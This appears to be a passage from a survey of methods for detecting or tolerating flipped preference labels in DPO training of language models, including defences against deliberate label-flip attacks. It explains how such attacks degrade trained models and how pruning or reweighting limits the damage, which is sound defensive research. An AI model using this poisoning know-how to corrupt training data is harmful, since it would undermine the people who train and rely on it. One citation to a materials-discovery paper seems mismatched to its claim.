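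They also applied the method to the original dataset, where human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) likewise calls influence scores promising for filtering preference data. The study, which used a single small dataset, found that simple gradient similarity was better than influence scores at finding helpful pairs but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

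Most other recent methods are designed to limit the damage without finding every flip. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), cDPO softens all labels according to the expected error rate, and rDPO corrects the loss for that rate. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested both with up to 30% of labels flipped at random. Both slowed the decline in the trained model's performance, but it still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates.

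Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the pairs whose labels would matter most if flipped. They rank pairs by the length of the possible shift, β‖v‖, where v is the difference between the two feature vectors and β is a constant of the training method. If the attacker can flip at most K labels, the trainer removes the K pairs with the longest shifts. The length doesn't depend on which response is labelled better, so an attacker can't change the ranking by flipping labels. For the same reason, the ranking doesn't show which labels are wrong, and the trainer may remove K pairs whose labels were never flipped.

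*PLC-DPO* (2026) instead estimates whether each pair is correctly labelled, flipped or close to a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested PLC-DPO on data with known flips and found that it corrected flipped and unflipped pairs in the same proportion as they occurred in the data. By this measure, PLC-DPO was no better than chance at choosing which pairs to correct.

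The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* did better, but it flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. If a tenth of all labels are flipped, more than three quarters of the flagged pairs are unflipped. Judges nevertheless preferred the resulting language model to one trained with standard DPO on clean labels in 53% to 55% of comparisons. The advantage did not shrink as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, so some of it probably did not come from finding flips.

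It is sometimes possible to estimate how many labels are flipped without knowing which ones. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) assumes that every label flips with the same probability ε. If an honest annotator would pick a response with probability p, the recorded label favours it with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) · p

This determines ε only if ε is below one half, because a flip rate of 20% produces the same labels as a flip rate of 80% with all preferences reversed. At 50%, the labels contain no information about the preferences.

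The estimate must also come from pairs the model didn't train on. A reward model that has fitted some of the flipped labels predicts them, so a flip rate estimated from its training data is too low.
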